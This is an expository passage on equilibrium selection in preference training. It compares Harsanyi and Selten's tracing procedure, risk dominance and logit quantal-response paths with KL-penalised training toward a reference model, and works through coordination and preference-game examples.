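Chen and colleagues tested random preference matrices, which are closer to preference training. They represented the policy as a table of probabilities for matrices with 10 responses and as a small neural network for those with 100. The network had three layers with ten hidden units, and its input was random noise because there was no prompt. All policies started as uniform distributions.

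When policies were stored as tables, the duality gap of optimistic multiplicative weights shrank exponentially on every matrix. The algorithm still did better than the alternatives when a neural network represented the policies. The regularized methods that converged used a penalty of 0.001, and their gap stopped shrinking at a level that depended on this penalty. MPO and two similar methods did not converge even after an extensive search over their settings.

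These experiments measured only the duality gap. Since the policies started uniform, the conservation lemma predicts that optimistic multiplicative weights with a tabular policy reaches the maximum-entropy equilibrium whenever some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. Chen and colleagues didn't report whether it did, or whether the network reached the same equilibrium. Neither they nor Leal tested the selection rule on a language model.

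## The tracing procedure: from prior beliefs to one equilibrium

In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi proposed the tracing procedure, which starts from prior beliefs about how each player will act and follows a path to one equilibrium. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made it the core of their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. Like training with a fixed reference model, tracing starts from a probability distribution and ends at an equilibrium that may depend on it. But the two methods use the distribution differently and can select different equilibria in the same preference game.

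### Harsanyi's problem

*Robust Equilibria under Linear Tracing Procedure* (Liu, 2011) illustrates the problem with a small coordination game in which two players each choose option 1 or option 2. Each player receives 1 if both choose option 1, 3 if both choose option 2, and nothing if their choices differ. The game has three equilibria: both choose option 1, both choose option 2, or each chooses option 1 with probability 3/4. If one player follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, both receive nothing, so they need a way to settle on the same equilibrium.

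In a two-player preference game, any two equilibrium policies win equally often against each other, so the coordination failure that worried Harsanyi can't occur.

Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that recommends exactly one strategy to each player, leaves no player with a reason to depart from it, and applies to every game in the same way. Van Damme (2002), in the survey *Strategic Equilibrium*, points out that the last requirement is strong, because it means the solution may depend only on the game's mathematical structure, not on the players' history or the setting in which they meet.

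### Following the path

The linear version of the procedure changes the payoffs gradually. For each t between 0 and 1, a player in the auxiliary game receives

t · u(own strategy, others' strategies) + (1 − t) · u(own strategy, prior).

At t = 0, each player chooses the best response to the prior, regardless of what the other players actually choose. At t = 1, the prior has no effect and the game is the original one. The procedure finds the equilibrium at t = 0 and follows it continuously as t rises. Van Damme interprets t as the players' confidence in the solution they have reached so far.

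In Liu's example, player 2 believes player 1 will choose options 1 and 2 with probabilities (1/2, 1/2), and player 1 believes player 2 will choose them with probabilities (4/5, 1/5). At t = 0, player 1 expects 0.8 from option 1 and 0.6 from option 2, so player 1 chooses option 1. Player 2 expects 0.5 from option 1 and 1.5 from option 2, so player 2 chooses option 2. These plans don't match, so one of the players has to change.

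As t rises, player 1 gives more weight to the fact that player 2 is choosing option 2. Player 1 becomes indifferent when

0.8(1 − t) = 3t + 0.6(1 − t),

which gives t = 1/16. Player 2 would switch to option 1 only at t = 1/2. Player 1 therefore switches first, both players now choose option 2, and neither has any reason to change again. The path ends at the equilibrium that pays 3. (Liu's text labels this end point as the mixed equilibrium, which is a slip.)

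Harsanyi wrote that the solution "heavily depends" on the prior, and even a small difference in beliefs can change the outcome. With player 1's belief fixed at (4/5, 1/5), the path leads to the payoff-3 equilibrium as long as player 2 gives option 1 a probability below about 0.733. Above that value, player 2 switches first and both players get a payoff of 1.

If both players would switch at the same t, the path branches. This happens with the prior probabilities 0.7 and 0.9 for option 1, where both players become indifferent at t = 1/6. From there, paths lead to all three equilibria, so the linear procedure doesn't select one. Harsanyi proved that the linear procedure has a unique outcome in almost all cases.

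The logarithmic version always selects one equilibrium, including in these exceptions, and it agrees with the linear version whenever that version selects one. It adds the term ε(1 − t)α Σ ln s(a) to each player's payoff, where s(a) is the probability that the player gives to action a, and α is a constant that reflects the scale of the payoffs. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, every action keeps a positive probability before t reaches 1. The procedure follows the path to t = 1 for a small ε and then lets ε go to zero. In the example with simultaneous switches, it ends at the mixed equilibrium. Van Damme reports that other mathematicians later found difficulties in the original construction and repaired it.

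A logarithmic penalty can also select an equilibrium without any prior. The result may differ from that of Harsanyi's linear procedure with a uniform prior, because the two methods bring in the payoffs differently. Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, start from uniform play and raise the weight on the payoffs relative to a logarithmic term. They proved that, in two-player games that pay only when the choices match, this path leads to the option with the largest sum of the square roots of the two payoffs. Suppose matching on option 1 pays the players 9 and 1, and matching on option 2 pays them 4 and 3. The sums are 4 and about 3.73, so the path leads to option 1. Harsanyi's procedure leads to option 2, because player 1 switches to option 2 at t ≈ 0.38, before player 2 would switch to option 1 at t = 0.5.

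### Source sets

Liu started from an equilibrium and asked which priors lead to it. The set of these priors is the equilibrium's source set. In the coordination game, a prior consists of the probabilities p₁ and p₂ that players 1 and 2 choose option 1, so the possible priors fill a square. The source set of the payoff-1 equilibrium covers one twelfth of the square, around the corner where both probabilities are 1. The source set of the payoff-3 equilibrium covers the rest, except for the border between the two regions, which is the source set of the mixed equilibrium.

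Liu proved that every source set is nonempty and closed. It is nonempty because each equilibrium belongs to its own source set. If the prior is already an equilibrium, the other players' actual strategies match the prior, so mixing the two payoffs changes nothing and it remains an equilibrium at every t. The same is true of a fixed reference model. Closed source sets include their borders, so a prior on a border between source sets belongs to more than one of them.

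Source sets need not be convex, so averaging two priors can lead to an equilibrium that neither prior leads to. For example, the priors (2/3, 1) and (1, 2/3) both belong to the source set of the payoff-3 equilibrium, but their average, (5/6, 5/6), leads to the payoff-1 equilibrium.

### Risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten used tracing to compare how risky equilibria are. In a game with two players, two options each and two equilibria in which neither player is indifferent, the test is to multiply the two players' losses from deviating alone at each equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other. In Liu's game the products are 3 × 3 = 9 and 1 × 1 = 1, so the payoff-3 equilibrium is both better and safer.

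The two criteria conflict in van Damme's version of the stag hunt, where two hunters each choose between a risky and a safe option. If both take the risk, each receives 4, but a hunter who takes the risk alone gets nothing. A hunter who plays safe receives 3 if the other takes the risk and 2 if both play safe. A hunter who deviates alone therefore loses 1 when both were taking the risk and 2 when both were playing safe. Multiplying the two hunters' losses gives 1 for the risky equilibrium and 4 for the safe one, so playing safe risk-dominates even though it gives each hunter half as much.

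For larger games, the definition relies on tracing, which starts from a prior that Harsanyi and Selten compute from the game. Each player assigns a probability z to the others following one of the two equilibria and chooses the best response. The other players don't know z and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In the stag hunt, a hunter takes the risk only if z, the probability that the other hunter takes it, is above 2/3, so the prior probability of taking it is 1/3. Tracing from that prior leads both hunters to play safe, which agrees with the test.

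Neither criterion helps in a preference game. Every equilibrium has a payoff of one half, so payoffs can't rank them. In the game of A, B and D, a player loses nothing by moving from the always-A equilibrium to the always-B equilibrium, so losses can't rank those two either. Harsanyi and Selten's full theory would still choose A. Before any tracing, it deletes any action if another action is a best response to all the same beliefs and to others as well. A is always a best response, but B is one only if the player is certain that the opponent won't submit D, so the theory deletes B.

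### Tracing a preference game

Tracing from a reference model μ instead of a computed prior is also straightforward. In the auxiliary game, the edges of the responses against an opponent who submits π′ are

tPπ′ + (1 − t)Pμ = P(tπ′ + (1 − t)μ).

Each player therefore faces an opponent who draws from the reference with probability 1 − t and from the current policy otherwise. At t = 0, each player maximizes its win rate against the reference, and at t = 1 the game is ordinary self-play.

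In the game of A, B and D, with the reference (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), the edges at t = 0 are 0.2 for A, 0.05 for B and −0.125 for D, so the path starts with a policy that always submits A. While t is below 1, the opponent still submits D some of the time, so A remains strictly better than B and the policy doesn't change. The path is still at pure A when it meets the whole segment of equilibria at t = 1. The logarithmic version also selects pure A, so the outcome doesn't depend on where one stops.

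Neither a vanishing KL penalty nor small unpenalized steps led to pure A from this reference. Other references widen the difference from the KL penalty:

| Reference (A, B, D) | Vanishing KL penalty | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0.05, 0.45, 0.50) | (0.10, 0.90, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0.05, 0.94, 0.01) | (0.05, 0.95, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

The reference odds of A to B have no effect under tracing, and every reference that gives D any probability leads to A.

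A short argument gives the general rule. Let π_t be the equilibrium policy of the auxiliary game, which both players submit, and let π\* be any equilibrium of the original game. Since π_t is a best response in the auxiliary game, and its edge against itself is zero,

t π\*ᵀPπ_t + (1 − t) π\*ᵀPμ ≤ (1 − t) π_tᵀPμ.

The first term is at least zero because an equilibrium policy never loses on average, so π\*ᵀPμ ≤ π_tᵀPμ for every t below 1. As t approaches 1, π_t approaches an equilibrium that wins at least as often against the reference as any other equilibrium does. The argument has the same form as the one for the KL penalty, but the KL penalty selects the equilibrium nearest to the reference.

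The reference can still affect a traced outcome through which mistakes it makes more often. For example, we can add a fourth response, X, that loses to A 60 percent of the time and to B 90 percent of the time, whereas D loses to A 90 percent of the time and to B 60 percent. Tracing then leads to always A if the reference produces D more often than X, and to always B if it produces X more often.

When some equilibrium uses every response, even this influence disappears. Every equilibrium then wins half its comparisons with any opponent, so the win rate against the reference can't distinguish them. The linear version therefore doesn't select among them, and the logarithmic version selects the one with the largest sum of log-probabilities, whatever the reference. In the game of E, F, G and H, that is about (0.42, 0.16, 0.13, 0.29). Harsanyi's remark about heavy dependence on the prior fits coordination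 games much better than this game. Under the KL penalty, by contrast, the choice among these equilibria depends entirely on the reference.

Tracing from a reference that includes every response also avoids weakly dominated policies, such as always B, because the opponent still makes every possible mistake with some probability until t reaches 1. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2025) extends both versions of tracing to games with several moves, where the paths lead to equilibria that are robust to small mistakes of this kind.

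Like tracing, Nash-MD trains against a mixture of the current policy and the reference, but its mixture is geometric rather than arithmetic. Suppose the reference submits D half the time and the current policy submits it one time in a million. With equal weights, the arithmetic mixture submits D a quarter of the time, while the geometric mixture gives it a weight of only about 0.0007 before rescaling. Once the policy has abandoned D, a Nash-MD player rarely faces it, and A's advantage over B fades. In tracing, the opponent keeps submitting D at a rate that depends only on t and the reference. Nash-MD's mixture also pulls the policy towards the reference, while tracing uses its mixture only as an opponent.

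### A belief about others or a pull on oneself

Harsanyi (1976), in *A solution concept for n-person noncooperative games*, describes the prior for a player as the other players' initial expectations about what that player will do. This prior doesn't restrain that player's own choices. A KL penalty, by contrast, uses the reference model to penalize each player's departures from it, not to predict what the opponent will do.

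For rare responses, using the reference as a belief gives a very different result from using it as a penalty. In the earlier example, where the reference favours b by 1000 to 1, a penalty of τ = 0.02 kept the probability of a at 13 percent, although judges prefer a 60 percent of the time. A player who expects the opponent to behave like the reference, but faces no penalty, submits a from the start because it beats b, and would do so even if judges preferred a only 50.1 percent of the time.

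The two roles can have opposite effects. In the cycle of A, B and C, the reference (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) favours A. With a KL penalty of τ = 0.1, A remains the most likely response, at 42 percent. Tracing starts with always C, which beats A, and stays there until t = 1/3. The policy then moves to an even mixture of B and C. After that, it offsets the reference's excess of A so that the mixture of policy and reference is exactly uniform. At t = 1/2, it gives A a probability of 1/6 and B and C 5/12 each. Both procedures end at the uniform policy, but A's probability approaches 1/3 from above under the KL penalty and from below under tracing.

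Harsanyi's prior also differs from a reference model in where it comes from. All the players compute the prior in the same way from the basic parameters of the game, whereas two developers with the same judge can have very different reference models. Harsanyi and Selten replace a set of equivalent actions with an even mixture of them, so two paraphrases that the judge treats alike receive equal probability. A KL penalty preserves the odds that the reference model gave them. In this respect, Harsanyi and Selten's theory was designed to exclude the kind of influence that a pretrained prior would have.

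The analogy is closer if a developer also uses the reference as an opponent. One who first trains a policy to beat samples from the reference, and then gradually replaces them with the policy's own samples, is following a rough version of the tracing path. With a KL penalty as well, the reference has both roles at once. If the penalty τ and the reference's share of the opponent, 1 − t, go to zero in a fixed ratio c = τ/(1 − t), the argument above selects the equilibrium that maximizes

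πᵀPμ − c KL(π‖μ).

In the game of A, B and D with the reference (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), the final odds of A to B are the reference odds multiplied by exp(0.15/c). With c = 0.15, A ends with about 73 percent. The result is the traced outcome when c is small and the KL projection when c is large.

### Objections and computational cost

Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, and van Damme finds their reasons unconvincing. In the stag hunt, a hunter gains if the other hunts stag, whatever he plans to do himself, so his promise to hunt stag conveys nothing. Van Damme notes that Harsanyi's later theory drops the payoff comparisons. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi 1995) measures each player's incentive to use each strategy and estimates from those incentives how likely each equilibrium is.

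In games larger than two by two, risk dominance can be circular, with one equilibrium dominating a second, the second a third, and the third the first. It can also disagree with other accounts of what cautious players would do. In Van Damme's n-player stag hunt, taking the risk yields 1 if everyone does so and 0 otherwise, while playing safe always yields x. With three players, tracing favours the risk when x is below about 0.38, but players who are slightly uncertain about the payoffs should take it only when x is below 1/3.

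Harsanyi and Selten's solution can also change when an action is listed twice, a weakness that matters for games full of paraphrases. They assume that players choose each action by mistake with the same small probability, so a duplicate doubles the chance of that mistake. Van Damme ends with a more general objection, a theorem by Norde and colleagues. Suppose a rule always gives an answer and maximizes the payoff when there is only one player. Suppose also that, whenever some players are committed to their part of a solution, the rest of the solution solves the game that remains for the others. Such a rule must accept every equilibrium.

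Researchers have used the theory despite such objections. The analysis in *General Social Agents* (2025) required one benchmark equilibrium for each game in a large collection, including a game with 10,051 symmetric equilibria. A slightly modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's method produced a benchmark for 1,487 of the games.

The tracing procedure defines an equilibrium but doesn't supply a way to compute it. *Computation of the Nash Equilibrium Selected by the Tracing Procedure* calls it non-constructive for this reason and proposes an algorithm that follows the path numerically. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2018), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, proved that finding the traced equilibrium is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with a reasonable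 amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. They proved the same for several related algorithms that start from a uniform prior. Unless PSPACE problems turn out to be easy, no algorithm can find the traced equilibrium efficiently in every game, even if it doesn't follow the path.

These theorems cover two-player games in general, and preference games are an easier special case. Each auxiliary game in a preference game has the same equilibria as a constant-sum game, so its equilibria form a convex set and the path never has to turn back to a smaller t. The path ends at the policy with the highest win rate against the reference among those with no positive entry in Pπ. A single linear program finds this policy in time polynomial in the number of responses. Solving that program directly is impractical for a language model, which has far too many possible responses to list.

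The theorem implies that, unless every PSPACE problem can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time training method reaches the traced equilibrium in every game that is not constant-sum. It doesn't show that training is slow or fails to find an equilibrium, because ordinary training doesn't follow the tracing path and may quickly reach some other equilibrium.

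## The logit path when equilibria are isolated

The equilibria of a two-player preference game form a connected set, because one player's gain is the other's loss. When both players can gain by making the same choice, as in the coordination game with payoffs of 1 and 3, the equilibria are usually isolated points. Both players may do worse at one equilibrium than at another. Shrinking the KL penalty still traces a path from the reference model to one of these points. Game theorists have studied this path with a uniform reference since the 1990s, as a model of players who make mistakes.

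### Quantal response equilibrium

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced quantal response equilibrium. In the logit version, which is the most common, a player chooses option a with probability proportional to exp(λu(a)), where u(a) is the option's expected payoff given how the other players actually behave, and λ measures precision. If one option earns 1 more than another, it is 1.6 times as likely at λ = 0.5 and 7.4 times as likely at λ = 2. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, that all satisfy this rule at once. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes it as replacing best responses with "better responses", so that players make a mistake less often when it loses them more payoff.

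A player with a KL penalty of strength τ and a uniform reference follows the same rule with λ = 1/τ. At λ = 0, everyone plays uniformly. As λ goes to infinity, quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in almost every game, the curve that starts at uniform play ends at exactly one Nash equilibrium. This curve is the main branch, or principal branch.

Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, proved the same for a much wider class of response rules. The thesis also gives an exception, a game in which two players each receive 1 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one. Uniform play is a quantal response equilibrium at every λ, but at λ = 2 the path splits, and its branches lead to all three Nash equilibria. The logit rule treats the two players identically, so it can't determine which player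 takes which option.

### Following the branch

*A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (Turocy, 2005) gives a reliable numerical method for following the main branch. The method treats λ as one more unknown and tracks position on the curve by arc length, the distance travelled along it, so λ can rise or fall from one step to the next. This matters where the branch turns back towards smaller λ, because raising λ in small steps and solving for the equilibrium each time fails there.

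Gambit, a free program for computing equilibria, uses this method. At each step, it moves a short distance in the direction of the curve, then uses Newton's method to return to the curve. The first step has a default arc length of 0.03, but λ changes by much less than that where the policies change quickly.

Other branches can exist besides the main one. Bland and Turocy (2024) explain in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that the number of quantal response equilibria is odd at almost every λ. Each additional branch therefore connects two Nash equilibria and turns around at some finite λ. In the coordination game, the main branch leads from uniform play to the payoff-3 equilibrium. A second branch connects the payoff-1 equilibrium to the mixed one and exists only when λ is above about 3.6, or τ below about 0.28.

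### Starting from a reference model

Suppose now that both players have the same reference model, which chooses option 1, the worse option, with probability p. Let x be the probability of option 1 under the trained policy. Against an opponent with this policy, option 1 earns x and option 2 earns 3(1 − x), a difference of 4x − 3. The equilibrium condition is therefore

ln(x/(1 − x)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + (4x − 3)/τ.

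If x is 3/4, the last term is zero and x must equal p, so the path can cross 3/4 only if it starts there. When p is above 3/4, option 1 earns more, so x is above p for every τ on the path. The only equilibrium in that range is always choosing option 1, and the path ends there. When p is below 3/4, the same argument in reverse shows that the path ends at always choosing option 2. If p is 3/4, the reference is the mixed equilibrium, which satisfies the condition at every τ.

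The path thus ends at the worse equilibrium exactly when p exceeds 3/4. Two nearly identical references can lead to opposite results:

| τ | Probability of option 1 from p = 0.74 | Probability of option 1 from p = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.734 | 0.766 |
| 1 | 0.698 | 0.784 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.931 |
| 0.2 | 0.000 | 0.998 |

At τ = 2 the two policies are still almost the same. At τ = 0.2 they are at opposite ends, and the players earn about 3 in one case and about 1 in the other.

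In a two-player preference game, the same change in the reference would make little difference. When responses A and B tie and both beat D, a shrinking KL penalty preserves the reference odds of A to B. If A's share of those two is 0.74 in one reference and 0.76 in the other, the trained policies end at 0.74 and 0.76. More generally, the equilibria of such a game form a convex set, and the point in that set nearest the reference moves continuously as the reference moves. When equilibria are isolated, there are none in between, so changing the reference has no effect on the end point until the reference crosses a threshold and the end point jumps to a different equilibrium.

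The argument for the 3/4 threshold doesn't depend on how the developer schedules the penalty. Resetting the reference after each round keeps the policy on the side of 3/4 where it started and moves it farther away. Multiplicative weights without a penalty does the same if both players start from the reference. The tracing procedure also has this threshold when the priors are equal, because option 1 is the best response to the prior only if p is above 3/4.

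The KL penalty and tracing can select different equilibria when the players have different references. If player 1's reference chooses option 1 with probability 0.7 and player 2's with probability 0.8, the path under the KL penalty ends at the payoff-1 equilibrium, while tracing from these priors ends at the payoff-3 equilibrium. The outcomes differ because, with player 2's probability at 0.8, the threshold for player 1's probability is about 0.694 under the KL penalty and 0.733 under tracing, and 0.7 lies between them.

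### Folds and jumps

The path from p = 0.74 turns back between τ = 1 and τ = 0.5, although it looks smooth in the table. As τ falls to about 0.934, x falls from 0.74 to 0.63. To continue along the path, τ then has to rise to about 0.965 while x drops to 0.41. After that, τ falls again and x goes to zero. A point where τ changes direction along the path is called a fold.

A training run that steadily lowers τ can't follow this detour. At τ = 0.934 the equilibrium it has been tracking disappears, and the policy jumps from x = 0.63 to the nearest remaining equilibrium, at x = 0.25, although τ has hardly changed. If the developer then raises τ, the policy doesn't jump back until τ reaches 0.965. The main branch has folds only when p is between about 0.731 and 0.75, so in this game folds indicate that the reference is close to the threshold.

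Here the jump lands on a later stretch of the same path, so the policy still reaches the equilibrium that the path selects. In other games the policy can land on a different branch. Gradual training may then reach a different equilibrium from the one the theory selects, which the arc-length method would find by following the main branch to its end.

Folds require several penalized equilibria at the same τ. This coordination game has only one when τ is above 1, because the log-odds ln(x/(1 − x)) rise by at least 4 for each unit of x while the payoff term rises by only 4/τ, so the two sides of the equilibrium condition are equal at only one x. A two-player preference game has a unique penalized equilibrium at every τ, so it has no folds, and a policy that stays at that equilibrium changes continuously with τ.

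Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, studied what happens when players change τ during learning. Their players follow a smooth form of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and τ is the exploration rate. The resting points of this learning process are quantal response equilibria. In one experiment, the players started at the better equilibrium of a stag hunt, where each receives 3 if both take the risk and 1.5 if both play safe. They raised their exploration rates and then lowered them back to zero. As the rates rose, the better equilibrium disappeared in a fold, and play jumped to the branch that leads to the safe equilibrium and stayed there when exploration ended. With equal exploration rates, the fold is at about τ = 0.36.

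Exploration can also have the opposite effect. In a game where the equilibrium with the higher payoffs was also the safer one, enough exploration led players to it from any starting point. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that exploring and then stopping can multiply or divide the players' payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game. When the players' interests conflicted, as in the battle of the sexes game, the outcome depended on how much each player explored and when.

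They also tested a larger game with ten options per player, in which both players' incentives follow a single shared function. Runs from a grid of starting points first settled at different equilibria. When exploration peaked, the runs converged to near-uniform play, and then all reached the same equilibrium. The temporary strong penalty had erased the influence of the starting policies by pulling players towards uniform play. A strong enough penalty towards a different reference model would also erase that influence, but the reference would still determine where the path began.

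### Risk dominance and unequal stakes

Turocy's paper states that in two-player games with two options each, the main branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. The logit path would then select the same equilibrium as Harsanyi and Selten's theory in these games. But Zhang found a mistake in the proof, which uses a stronger condition than risk dominance. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2016) showed that the path does not always select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

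Zhang's analysis gives two conditions under which Turocy's conclusion does hold for a uniform reference. One is that both players' best responses to uniform play belong to the same equilibrium. The other is that the players have equal stakes. A player's stakes are the sum of what they would lose by deviating alone from each of the two equilibria. Both conditions hold in the game with payoffs 1 and 3.

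Neither holds in the following game. If both players choose option 1, player 1 receives 9 and player 2 receives 1. If both choose option 2, each receives 3.5. If their choices differ, they receive nothing. The products are 9 for option 1 and 12.25 for option 2, so option 2 is risk-dominant. But player 1's best response to uniform play is option 1, while player 2's is option 2. The stakes also differ, at 12.5 for player 1 and 4.5 for player 2.

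Let a₁ and a₂ be player 1's payoffs from matching on options 1 and 2, and b₁ and b₂ player 2's. Zhang's approximation for such games implies that the path leads to option 1 if

(a₁ − a₂)/√(a₁ + a₂) + (b₁ − b₂)/√(b₁ + b₂) > 0.

In this game the sum is about 1.56 − 1.18, so the path leads to option 1. Solving the exact logit condition numerically gives the same result.

Player 1 prevails because it has more at stake. At any given λ, a player with larger payoff differences chooses the better option with higher probability, so player 1 settles on option 1 sooner than player 2 settles on option 2. Multiplying player 2's payoffs by four reverses the outcome, though it doesn't affect which equilibrium is risk-dominant. Giving player 2 a quarter of player 1's τ has the same effect. So when two players train with separate penalties, the ratio of the penalties can determine which equilibrium the path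 reaches, even if both go to zero.

*Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) proves essentially the same selection result by another method. The result covers every response rule that treats players and options symmetrically and depends only on payoff differences, if the game's payoffs meet certain conditions.

With more than two options, simple rules become less reliable. In one of Zhang's examples, a player who chooses the row option against an opponent who chooses the column option receives:

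| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option 1** | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| **Option 2** | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| **Option 3** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Option 1 has the highest payoff when both players choose the same option. It is also the best response whenever the opponent is at least 50 percent likely to choose it. Option 3 is the best response to uniform play. Zhang used Gambit to follow the main branch, which led to option 2.

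### How the form of the penalty matters

Dong and Zhang's logarithmic penalty is the forward KL penalty with a uniform reference, up to a constant. As the weight on payoffs rises, their path leads to the equilibrium with the larger sum of square roots. That sum is 4 for (9, 1) and about 3.74 for (3.5, 3.5), so their path also selects (9, 1) rather than the risk-dominant equilibrium.

The proof shows where the square roots come from. For each option, let U be the weight on payoffs multiplied by the probability that both players choose that option. At equilibrium, the quantity

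U/((1 + aU)(1 + bU))

must be the same for every option, where a and b are the players' payoffs from matching on it. As U grows from zero, this quantity rises to a peak of 1/(√a + √b)² and then falls. The common level starts at zero and rises along the path until it reaches the lowest peak. The option with that peak passes over to the other side, where its U can grow without limit. The level then falls, and the other options retreat. In the example the peaks are 1/16 for option 1 and 1/14 for option 2, so option 1 gets there first.

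Zhang compared six response rules, including the logit and logarithmic ones, in games with two options. The choice of rule hardly changed which games lead to each equilibrium, so the penalty matters only in close cases. For example, when the payoffs are (8.375, 1) for option 1 and (4.125, 3.5) for option 2, the sums of square roots are 3.894 and 3.902, so the logarithmic path leads to option 2, but the logit path leads to option 1.

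These results don't extend far beyond two players. Dong and Zhang give a three-player example in which one option gives payoffs of (16, 1, 1) and the other gives each player 4.41. The path leads to the first option, even though its sum of square roots is smaller (6 versus 6.3). They also warn that their proof relies on players receiving nothing when their choices differ and doesn't supply a comparable rule for logit responses.

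The threshold of 3/4, in contrast, is the same under both KL penalties. When the opponent chooses option 1 with probability 3/4, a player is indifferent between the options, so only the penalty affects the player's choice. Any penalty that is smallest at the reference then returns the player to p. The form of the penalty can matter more in a preference game with ties, where replacing the ordinary KL penalty with forward KL raised A's final share from 50 to 70 percent.

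### Duplicated and dominated options

Listing an option twice makes it twice as likely under uniform play as an option listed once, which can change where the path ends. Suppose the worse option in the 1-and-3 game appears k times, and players match if they choose any of its copies. A uniform reference gives these copies a total probability of k/(k + 1). With two copies, the path still leads to the payoff-3 equilibrium. With four, the total is 0.8, which is above the threshold, and both players get a payoff of 1.

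An option that no equilibrium uses can have a similar effect. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (Hilbe, 2011) discusses a game in which two players receive 180 each for coordinating on "high" and 90 each for coordinating on "low". The second player also has a safe option worth 40. If the second player chooses it, the first player receives 160 for "low" and nothing for "high". The logit path leads to "high" when the safe option is listed once and to "low" when it is listed twice. At the start of the path, the second player chooses the safe option a third of the time if it is listed once and half the time if it is listed twice, so the extra copy makes "low" more attractive to the first player early on.

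This problem is hard to avoid, because Hilbe proved that no rule that depends differentiably on the payoffs can both ignore duplicate columns and always rate a strictly dominated option below the best one. Zhang proved the stronger result that, in symmetric two-player games, adding a single strictly dominated option with suitable payoffs can make the logit path end at any strict symmetric equilibrium.

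In these examples the starting point is uniform over the options the modeller lists, so listing an option twice raises its total starting probability. A reference model removes this effect if it divides the option's probability among the copies. Only their combined reference probability matters, as with paraphrases in a preference game. If the safe option has probability 1/3, splitting it into two copies with probability 1/6 each changes nothing.

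Hilbe's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns rules that depend only on the payoff matrix, and this path also depends on the reference. For a language model, the cancellation is exact only when all the wordings of an answer have the same payoffs. The cancellation also doesn't correct a reference that gives one kind of answer too much probability in total.

The reference can also limit the influence of dominated options. In Zhang's example, two players each receive 5 if both choose option 1 and 4 if both choose option 2. If they choose differently, the player who chose option 1 receives 2 and the other receives 1. The path from uniform play leads to option 1. Zhang then adds a third option that always gives the player who chooses it at least 1 less than option 2 would, but gives 7 to an opponent who chooses option 2. The path now leads to option 2, although neither player ends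 up using the third option.

With a reference model, the outcome depends on the new option's initial probability. If options 1 and 2 are equally likely, option 2 has the higher initial payoff only when the new option's probability exceeds 1/8. If that probability is small enough, the path leads to option 1 again. In the game of A, B and D, by contrast, the reference probability of D had no effect on the final split between A and B under a vanishing KL penalty. When equilibria are isolated, a response that training later eliminates can still determine which equilibrium the path reaches.

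### Paths that end at refined equilibria

The logit path can end at an equilibrium that a small mistake by the opponent would make unattractive, such as one that uses a weakly dominated option. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that avoids this. It also starts from any reference that gives every strategy a positive probability and uses a KL penalty to that reference, but each player calculates payoffs as if the opponents sometimes made mistakes. The probability of a mistake shrinks to zero along the path while λ grows exponentially faster, so any advantage against those mistakes eventually becomes decisive.

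The limit is a normal-form perfect equilibrium, meaning each strategy remains a best response when the other players make certain small mistakes. In the game of A, B and D, the opponent in this variant still submits D by mistake, and λ times the probability of that mistake goes to infinity. The path therefore ends at always A, as tracing does, from any reference that includes every response.

A game can still have several normal-form perfect equilibria, in which case the reference again helps select one. In the 1-and-3 game, both pure equilibria are perfect because each is a strict best response to itself, so requiring perfection doesn't rule out the worse one.

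Hou and colleagues designed their method for games with several moves, where the number of complete strategies can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. They avoid listing these strategies by working with the probabilities of action sequences. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) uses an entropy term to develop a related path for such games. This path leads to a sequential equilibrium, in which each player's plan is optimal at every decision, including decisions that play never reaches. McKelvey and Palfrey's logit path for these games also approaches a sequential equilibrium, but it is harder to follow numerically because some of the variables that describe it can go to minus infinity.

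## Training set-ups whose equilibria are isolated and unequal

A reference model can lock training into a worse outcome only if the training game has separate equilibria. A two-player preference game with one fixed judge does not have them, but they can appear when training involves more than two players, players who dislike risk, a judge that changes with the policy, or a reward for agreement.

### Starting policies in two-action games

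The simplest case is two models that train against each other without a penalty. In *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic*, Wang, Acharya and colleagues (2025) analysed this case for games in which both players have the same two options and the same payoffs. Exponential weights is another name for multiplicative weights.

In the coordination game with payoffs 1 and 3, the threshold is again a probability of 3/4 for option 1, the worse option. Wang, Acharya and colleagues proved that if both players start on the same side of this threshold, they converge to that side's equilibrium exponentially fast for any step size η.

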